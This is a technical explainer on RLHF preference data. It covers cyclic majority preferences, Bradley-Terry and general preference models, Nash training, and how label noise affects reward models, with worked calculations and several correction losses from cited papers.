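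Developers can combine individual votes into one label later, but they can't recover votes they have discarded. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in four datasets but could do so in only two. In PRISM, no two people had judged the same conversation, and the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha used contained only combined scores, with no record of who had given them.

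## When preferences form cycles

Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee that a reward model can fit them. The Marquis de Condorcet published the standard example in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent.

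For a two-to-one vote, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the winner's reward margin is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But the margins are differences between three scores, so they have to sum to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, with the same number of votes on each pair. To predict those odds, a reward model would need a score margin of 0.69 (the natural log of 2) for every pair, but the three margins around the cycle must sum to zero. Because the loss for each pair is the same convex function of its margin, the total loss is lowest when the three margins are equal, so all three are zero. The reward model therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per vote, the same as guessing, while a model that could predict two-to-one odds for each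 pair would reach 0.637.

With equal rewards, policy training should leave the relative probabilities of the three responses as they were in the reference model. In practice, the rewards will differ slightly by accident, and training can amplify those differences. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, an accidental difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the probability of the higher-reward response, relative to the other, by about seven.

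### When a reward function exists

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the response most people prefer in each pair gets the higher reward, by any margin. This is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one can order the responses so that each beats all the later ones, then assign any decreasing series of numbers as rewards.

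When every pair of responses has a winner, checking sets of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Preferences without cycles can still violate the Bradley-Terry formula. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 55%, a reward model can get the order right but not all three probabilities.

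The paper also estimates how likely cycles are when every annotator has a strict ranking. For three responses, the team drew at random the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For $n$ responses and at least three annotators with random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also under the Luce model, in which each response has a weight $\lambda$ and those with larger weights tend to rank higher.

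A simple calculation shows why the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Three annotators with random rankings of three responses produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten non-overlapping sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1 - 0.944^{10} = 44\%$. With 150 responses it is at least 94%. However, the share of all sets of three that form cycles stays at 5.6%, so a reward model may still make few mistakes even when some are certain.

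The Luce result doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. Under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\ln\lambda$ as the reward, so a reward model could describe the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles appear only in the majority votes of a small panel. For a fixed set of responses with different values of $\lambda$, hiring more annotators would eventually remove the cycles.

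### Pooling, changing criteria and chance

A single annotator can also produce a cycle by changing criteria. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* gives the example of someone who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2 and sentence 2 to sentence 3 for their grammar, but sentence 3 to sentence 1 for its fluency. It proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by counting such cycles, which avoids the extra work of repeating comparisons.

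Chance errors produce cycles too, especially on near-ties. Suppose a judge really ranks the responses A, B, C but picks the better response in each pair only with probability $q$. A cycle appears if the judge gets only A against C wrong, or gets only that pair right:

$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2 q = q(1-q)$$

A judge who guesses every time produces cycles in 25% of sets of three. A judge who gets each pair right with probability $q = 84\%$, which would explain the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, produces them in 13%. Even a judge who gets only one pair in 20 wrong produces them in about 5%.

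More labels per pair will remove cycles caused by chance, and clearer instructions may remove those caused by changing criteria. Neither would remove the cycle in the example of Condorcet's three annotators, because they made no mistakes.

### Testing whether chance is enough

Researchers need repeated judgments of the same three pairs to rule out chance as the cause of a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle A-B-C-A and its reverse are equally likely, because the score differences around the loop sum to zero. If each comparison goes to a randomly chosen one of Condorcet's three annotators, the first cycle is eight times as likely as the reverse. A cycle that repeatedly appears in the same direction is therefore evidence against a single set of scores. Distinguishing a two-to-one preference from an even split takes about 35 votes per pair, or more than 100 for all three.

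Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a more general test. They had seven open-weight language models compare pairs of items from a set of 50 in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

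If each choice reflects one underlying ranking plus independent noise, preferences should be clearest between the items furthest apart in the ranking. So when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The team measured how far the data fell short of this rule on average. They then simulated data from a single ranking, where the chance of winning could be any increasing function of the gap between two items' scores, and checked whether the simulated shortfalls were as large.

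They rarely were. With the wording and order held fixed, the real shortfalls were significantly larger for every model and task. A shortfall doesn't have to be a cycle. Choosing A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time would also count. But some shortfalls were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

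#### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models that also allows for random answers. On new pairs, this mixture usually predicted the language model's choices as well as a single ordering or better. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings, which counts each by its weight, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

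These orderings don't necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which can only be confusion. Multiple orderings also don't explain all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the test found significant violations but the mixture needed only one ordering. Correlated errors are another possible cause, and the team says its method can't distinguish them from multiple orderings.

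The same method found several orderings in people's pooled choices about the car. The ordering with the most weight, 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. This fits the idea that pooling combines groups with opposite priorities, though people were choosing whom to protect in a dilemma, not comparing responses to a prompt.

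### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Several teams have counted cycles in judgments of actual responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used prompts from AlpacaEval and averaged each judgment over both orders of the responses. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3 judges on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and HelpSteer2, which has only two, too few for a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o's labels form cycles on Nectar, which also has several responses per prompt.

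| Judge | Responses | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nectar | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |

The rates are only roughly comparable. Tripathi and colleagues count a tie between A and C as a violation if A beats B and B beats C. The rates also depend on whether researchers count sets of three or whole prompts, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports both. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

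Chance errors alone could explain most of the cycle rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the order of the responses affected its judgments on more than 96% of the prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three responses came from models of similar quality, as expected when responses are nearly tied. But it still produced some cycles on prompts where reversing the order never changed its choice, so position bias can't be the only cause.

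A judge that produces fewer cycles is not necessarily more accurate. Gemini-2.5-flash produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o on long answers, but the two matched human labels at nearly the same rate (68% and 69%). Asking a judge to reason before answering increased the number of cycles in two of the studies, and in one of them it also improved accuracy.

### Why nobody knows the rate for people

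No published study appears to report how often people's comparisons of responses form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that there is no curated dataset of cyclic human preferences.

Most preference datasets can't contain a cycle. A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of all three pairs, whereas a typical dataset has one pair per prompt. Jahan and colleagues point out that even with three responses, the comparisons may not allow a test. If annotators already prefer B to both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle.

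The way developers collect labels can also rule out cycles. InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the responses to a prompt at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Neither can labels derived from scores, such as HelpSteer2's ratings or Reddit votes. Someone whose choices between pairs would have formed a cycle has to put the responses in order when asked to rank them.

The closest evidence from people comes from 33,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called Arena. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among the weaker of the 20 models. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), which uses the same data, gpt4all-13b-snoozy beats RWKV-4-Raven-14B, RWKV beats chatglm-6b, and chatglm beats gpt4all. GPT-4 beats every other model in that analysis.

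This is a cycle among models, whose win rates come from different people asking different questions. It could also be due to chance. The data contain an average of about 174 votes per pair of models, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the true win rate between two weak models of similar quality may easily be within that margin of 50%.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

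A network trained to read two responses together and predict which one people prefer can represent cycles. However, its prediction can depend on the order of the responses, and comparing all pairs among 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, whereas scoring each response with a reward model takes 100.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each response gets two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and

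$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(x_A y_B - y_A x_B)$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order of presentation doesn't matter. Three vectors 120 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 0.8, represent Condorcet's example. The expression in brackets is then $0.8 \times \sin 120° = 0.69$ for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. This gives two-to-one odds in each comparison, which a scalar reward can't produce for all three. If $y$ is the same for every response, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

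The team built four datasets of artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. No scalar reward could have exceeded 67% on complete cycles of three responses, because any ranking of the three gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

On RewardBench, the general model raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 74.9% to 82.3%, and of an 8-billion-parameter model from 90.6% to 91.9%. Each RewardBench item has one chosen and one rejected response, so these gains can't come from representing cycles. In a later comparison on RewardBench 2, using the same two base models, the general model had almost no advantage. The best general model scored 56.4% against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry at the smaller size, and both scored 70.1% at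 the larger size.

#### Nash training

A preference model that allows cycles gives no single number for the policy to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two policies:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The aim is to find a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In Condorcet's example, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose two-thirds of comparisons to one that always answered C.

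Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the solution mixes responses only if no single response beats all the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The solution always gives the fourth, although nearly half of people prefer the other response in each comparison.

Nash training would also change the result for the three answers about South Africa's president. The short answer beat each of the others with 60% of the vote, so the policy would always give it. Bradley-Terry training favored the careful answer because that answer did so well against the padded one. Under Nash training, the padded answer would no longer affect the choice between the other two, but the policy would never give the careful answer, a compromise that nobody ranked last.

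In practice, developers sample several responses to each prompt, estimate how often each would beat the others, and make the winners more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two such methods, SPPO and their own GPO. The table compares AlpacaEval 2 results for Bradley-Terry and the general preference model after three rounds.

| Preference model size and method | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Change in average length |
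|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | +17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | +20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | +22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | +65% |

The general model won more comparisons in all four cases, but it also produced longer responses. After adjustment for length, it did worse every time.

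#### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add the two kinds of model together:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + c(A,B)\big)$$

Here $c(A,B)$ is the cyclic part, which works like the general preference model. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and only 0.5 for A over C. Rewards of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C give margins of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Subtracting these margins from the log-odds leaves a pure cycle, with 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A.

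The team made this split because a general preference model with fixed-size vectors can't always represent a response that beats every member of a complicated cycle. A separate scalar reward can handle this case by giving that response a high enough score.

At the smaller size, the combined model scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2, 1.2 points above the better of the two older models. At the larger size, it scored 71.0%, a gain of 0.9 points. The paper emphasizes the larger model's gain on prompts with several equally correct answers, but the rise from 73.5% to 74.5% is one more success in 102. Removing individual design features from the larger model changed its average by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, so the 0.9-point gain could come from such details. The model's two parts also didn't separate cleanly, and the team accepts that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

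Policies improved more. With the smaller preference model, the full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. But the full method's formula gives extra weight to the scalar part early in training. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the scalar part has 1.58. The improvement may come more from the scalar rewards than from the cycles.

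### Whether to give up scalar rewards

The measured rates of cycles don't justify replacing a scalar reward with a preference model for general use. When three responses to a prompt form a cycle, a scalar reward has to get one of the three pairs wrong. If 5% of prompts had real cycles, it would get 1.7% of pairs wrong for this reason, and even at 15% it would get only 5% wrong. InstructGPT's reward model mispredicted more than a quarter of its labels, so most of its errors probably had other causes. The judges' rates also include cycles that arise by chance, which a preference model shouldn't learn.

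Contested questions are the most likely exception. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, treats Bradley-Terry as an approximation and reports that cycles cluster in the roughly one-quarter of pairs that are subjective or controversial. Its developers check labels against a reward model tested on human-verified data, and correct or give less weight to labels that conflict with it. *ELSPR* (2025) removes cyclic judgments from the data used to train language-model judges. Both approaches make sense if the cycles are errors, but if the cycles come from groups with different tastes, cleaning the data hides the disagreement.

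Developers could find out why preferences form cycles by having the same annotators compare all three pairs of responses for a sample of contested prompts, then repeat the comparisons. Until somebody does, the best-supported choice is to keep scalar rewards and work on improving the labels.

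## Wrong labels and training methods that correct for them

Researchers usually study label noise, such as misclicks and choices made without reading, by deliberately swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. They have also designed several loss functions meant to help a reward model learn the right preferences despite wrong labels.

### What random flips do to a reward

Suppose that a share $q$ of correct labels would favor response A, and that each label flips with probability $e$, the noise rate. A recorded label for A is either a correct label that survived or a label for B that flipped:

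$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

With a true margin of 2, 88.1% of correct labels favor A. If 30% of labels flip, A's share falls to $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.881 = 65.2\%$, and the best-fitting margin is $\ln(0.652/0.348)$, or about 0.63. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than a third of the true margin.

Larger margins shrink more. However much better A is, on average no more than 70% of the recorded labels can favor it, so the learned margin can't exceed $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

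| True margin | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned margin with 30% flips | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Noisy labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. After the flips, the best-fitting margins for the three pairs are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81. The first two add up to 1.26 rather than 0.81, so no set of rewards can match all three. The ranking still stays the same if annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the flips shrink every response's Borda count by the same formula.

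Flips also make labels less informative. If the true preference for A is only slightly above 50%, flipping 30% of labels shrinks that margin to 40% of its true size, so detecting it takes $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels. With 40% flipped, it takes 25 times as many.

### How much accuracy survives

The flipping experiment by Shen and colleagues covered four reward models and four public datasets. For each model trained with 30% of the labels flipped, the table gives accuracy on held-out pairs as a share of the model's peak accuracy.

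| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but these percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would still achieve 71% of that peak.

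A peak accuracy of about 70% is realistic for HH-RLHF. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, reached roughly that with a reward model built on Llama-2-7B. A model that keeps 78.9% of a 70% peak has an accuracy of 55.2%. Its margin above chance falls from 20 points before the label flips to 5.2 points afterwards, so it keeps only 26% of that margin. With a peak of 66%, it would keep 13%. The best result in the table, 95.4%, corresponds to keeping about 84% of the margin if the peak is also 70%.

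Random flips shouldn't change the ranking, so the lost accuracy must have another source. The derivation assumes enough similar pairs for the errors to average out, and a finite dataset may not have them. A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels, which may be why Llama-2-7B lost the most on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. The chat version of Llama-2-7B lost much less accuracy, but Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it had probably learned many of these preferences from unflipped labels.

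On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between the Llama-2-Chat model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, and the noise made it more cautious. The smaller gap doesn't show that the noise made the model better, since a model that always predicted 50% would have no gap by this measure.

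Wrong labels in the test data also distort the results, by the same formula. If 16% of the test labels have flipped, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will match only $0.16 + 0.68 \times 0.9 = 77\%$ of the test labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary training reached a higher peak than their noise-reducing methods on HH-RLHF's original validation labels, but not after GPT-4 had cleaned those labels. The ordinary model had apparently learned some of the errors that the training and validation sets shared.

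### How many labels are wrong

Nobody has the correct labels for a public preference dataset, so researchers have to estimate the noise rate indirectly. If two annotators each make errors independently at rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies a noise rate of 16%. The 76% agreement that Shen and colleagues quote for an OpenAI summarization dataset implies 14%. Agreement of 60%, at the low end of what AI companies have reported, implies 28%.

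Counting differences of taste and near-ties as errors makes these estimates too high, while mistakes that annotators share make them too low.

Papers on noise often cite a higher range. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both put the share of noisy pairs at 20% to 40%, citing the same earlier study. That is close to the rate at which two annotators disagreed in the examples above, 24% to 40%. If the range comes from disagreement rates, it overstates the noise considerably, because either annotator's error can cause a disagreement.

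#### Asking reward models

Another approach is to look for labels that a trained reward model contradicts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. In about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on those labels.

Some of these labels look plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the chosen response was "That's a tough one." The rejected response was a paragraph of sensible advice, and the models scored it 5.86 points higher on average. But many margins were close to zero. In one such pair, both responses asked the user what kind of running program they wanted. A slightly negative margin on a pair like this doesn't mean the label is wrong.

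To check the measure, the team sorted held-out pairs by average margin, split them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label each pair. GPT-4's label matched the original for 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest. This is good evidence that very negative margins often indicate wrong labels, although GPT-4 and the reward models could have the same biases.

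The team also trained a reward model on only the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins. It did worse than chance on the validation set, but after the team flipped the labels, the pairs were about as useful as ordinary data. This is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong than it seems, because the team selected pairs that contradicted the rest of the dataset, and training on them was bound to teach the opposite of the majority pattern. A minority of annotators with different tastes would produce the same result, and so would HH-RLHF's two sets of instructions.

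#### What a Cleanlab flag means

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model that didn't train on it, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged |
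|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The audit by Pan and colleagues does not show that HH-RLHF has 27 times as many wrong labels as PKU-SafeRLHF. They train models to score single responses, and their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are twice the number of pairs in its training set, so the audit seems to have treated each chosen response as good and each rejected response as bad. But a response can be chosen because the alternative was terrible or rejected because the alternative was excellent, and a model that sees only one response can't take the other's quality into account.

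A model that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels, and the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP are not far from half. The other three datasets rate each response on its own for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, and these ratings are much easier to predict from a single response. Much of the difference in the table may therefore come from the format of the labels.

A label that Cleanlab flags conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so it is worth checking by hand, but either the label or the model could be wrong. Cleanlab also misses systematic errors, because the model learns them as part of the pattern.

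### Errors that cluster on certain prompts

So far, we have assumed that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Real errors are probably more common when comparisons are hard to judge, such as those involving long technical answers or arithmetic that annotators don't check.

Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the better response still gets about 80% of the labels on clear-cut pairs. But if all the errors fall on one type of prompt that makes up a quarter of the data, then 80% of the labels for that type are wrong. For those prompts, the reward model learns a margin of about −1 when the true margin is 2, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

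Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of clustering in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They used a small model to score each pair on features such as response length, then flipped the labels of the pairs whose scores passed a threshold. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the result with DPO and tested how often its implicit rewards ranked unflipped pairs correctly. On HH Golden, a dataset in which the chosen responses are easy to tell from the rejected ones, accuracy fell from 99% without flips to 84% with 20% of labels flipped and 59% with 40%.

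On UltraFeedback, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' DPO model fell from 68.2% to 55.4% when 30% of the labels were flipped, so it kept 81% of its original accuracy. Shen and colleagues' reward model, which was about the same size, kept 95% when the same share of UltraFeedback labels was flipped at random. The comparison is rough because the training methods differed and Xu and colleagues removed pairs with close ratings before flipping any labels, but the direction of the difference fits the calculation above.

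### Corrections that use one noise rate

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the chosen response. With $m$ for the margin of chosen over rejected and $\ell(m) = -\ln\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$$

With $e = 0.2$, the best margin for a single pair is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ instead of infinity. This limits how far training pushes the margin to fit any one label, including a wrong one.

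On average, though, label smoothing has the same effect as a second round of random flips, so it doesn't undo the first. In the earlier example, flipping 30% of the labels reduced a margin of 2 to 0.63, and smoothing with $e = 0.3$ would reduce it further, to 0.24. The benefit of smoothing therefore has to come from reducing memorization.

#### The unbiased loss

A second method, called rDPO when it is used with DPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

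$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label has margin $m$. With probability $1-e$ the label survives and the loss is the expression above. With probability $e$ it flips, and $m$ and $-m$ trade places. In the average of the two cases, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and the terms in $\ell(m)$ add up to

$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

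The average loss therefore equals the loss that correct labels would have given, and with enough data the reward model recovers the true margin of 2.

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance of the gradient, and it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. For a correct label and a flipped one on the same pair, the gradients of the ordinary loss differ by 1. Dividing by $1-2e$ raises that difference to $1/(1-2e)$, which is 2.5 at a noise rate of 30% and 5 at 40%. The variance that the flips add to the gradient is then 6.25 or 25 times as large, the same factors by which flips raised the number of labels needed for a near-tie.

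Xu and colleagues show that the unbiased loss also adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the size of the ordinary gradient, or 0.75 at a noise rate of 30%. Training therefore keeps pushing a pair's scores apart even when the model already ranks the pair correctly with near certainty, and wrong labels on similar pairs are needed to offset this. If the data are cleaner than the developer assumed, there are too few wrong labels to do so, and the margins on clear-cut pairs grow without limit.

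#### The likelihood of the recorded label

Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a loss for reward models, URM, and the equivalent for DPO, UDPO. Up to a constant, both equal

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\ln\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the flip formula from the start of this section. It takes the model's prediction $\sigma(m)$, which is meant to describe the true preference, and turns it into a prediction about the recorded label. Training then maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. In the example with 30% flips, the bracket equals 65.2% when the margin is 2, so the model can fit the noisy labels while keeping the true margin.

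With enough data, this loss has the same best margin as the unbiased loss, but it treats individual pairs differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls the margin towards the recorded label, assuming a noise rate of 20%.

| Loss | Model firmly rejects the label (margin −3) | Model undecided (margin 0) | Model firmly accepts the label (margin 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
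| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Unbiased | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Under the ordinary loss, the labels that most strongly contradict the model's predictions have the most influence. The likelihood loss gives these labels little influence, because a label that contradicts a confident prediction is probably wrong. This protects the model from wrong labels once it has learned the general pattern, but it also slows learning from a correct label on a pair the model misjudges, such as two answers to a long sum where the wrong one looks better.

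Wang, Liu and colleagues tune the noise rate like any other training setting instead of estimating it. Their proof that setting it too high does no harm assumes that true preferences are certain, so that without errors everyone would choose the same response. If 60 people in 100 sincerely prefer a short answer and the developer sets the noise rate to 40%, the loss treats all 40 dissenting votes as errors. The margin that minimizes the loss is then infinite, when it should be 0.41.

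### Corrections that learn who or what is unreliable

Using a single noise rate means assuming that all annotators are equally accurate. Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, instead estimates a reliability $\eta$ for each annotator, the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts, here whether each label is correct, and updating the model.

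In the first step, RE-PO calculates the probability $w$ that a label is correct from the model's current prediction $p$ for the chosen response and the annotator's reliability:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the model gives the chosen response a 5% chance of being better. Then $w = 0.045/(0.045+0.095) = 0.32$. In the second step, the model trains on this pair with a target of 0.32 instead of 1. RE-PO then moves the annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels in the current batch and repeats the cycle.

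As long as the reliability $\eta$ is above one half, $w$ is always higher than $p$, so the model still moves towards the recorded label, though with a pull of 0.27 in this example instead of 0.95. The paper's claim that a very low $w$ reverses the direction of training therefore doesn't follow from the formula. The gradient is identical to that of the likelihood loss with $e = 1 - \eta$. When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, RE-PO treats them all as one person and becomes the likelihood loss with a noise rate that it learns during training.

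Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value, provided the model already predicts true preferences perfectly. When they added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, the estimates were close to the true values. In practice, more than half of RE-PO's gain over ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B depended on the starting value. RE-PO's length-adjusted win rate was 35.5% when the reliability started at 0.9, but only 30.9% to 31.4% with three other starting values, compared with 28.5% for DPO.

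The team also applied RE-PO to MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators, and the resulting policies beat those trained with ordinary DPO. They didn't report a version with one shared reliability, so we can't tell how much the individual estimates contributed. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes may also look unreliable, because the method measures reliability by agreement with a model that mostly reflects the other annotators' preferences.

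#### Weighting votes and consensus

When several people label the same pair, their reliabilities can decide a split vote. Suppose one annotator with a reliability of 0.9 prefers A and two with a reliability of 0.6 prefer B. If their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

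*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, presents a method called RGPO. It estimates annotators' reliability and infers the most likely correct label for each pair, even if only a minority of annotators chose it. It also gives pairs with a strong consensus more influence on training. The researchers report better results than widely used baselines, but this weighting also reduces the influence of pairs on which people disagree for good reasons.

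#### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the likelihood loss but replaces $e$ with the output of a small logistic regression. Its inputs are the average of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards, and the size of the gap between the two responses on each of these. These inputs stay the same when the chosen and rejected responses swap places, so the regression estimates only how likely a pair is to be mislabeled, and the language model has to learn which response is better.

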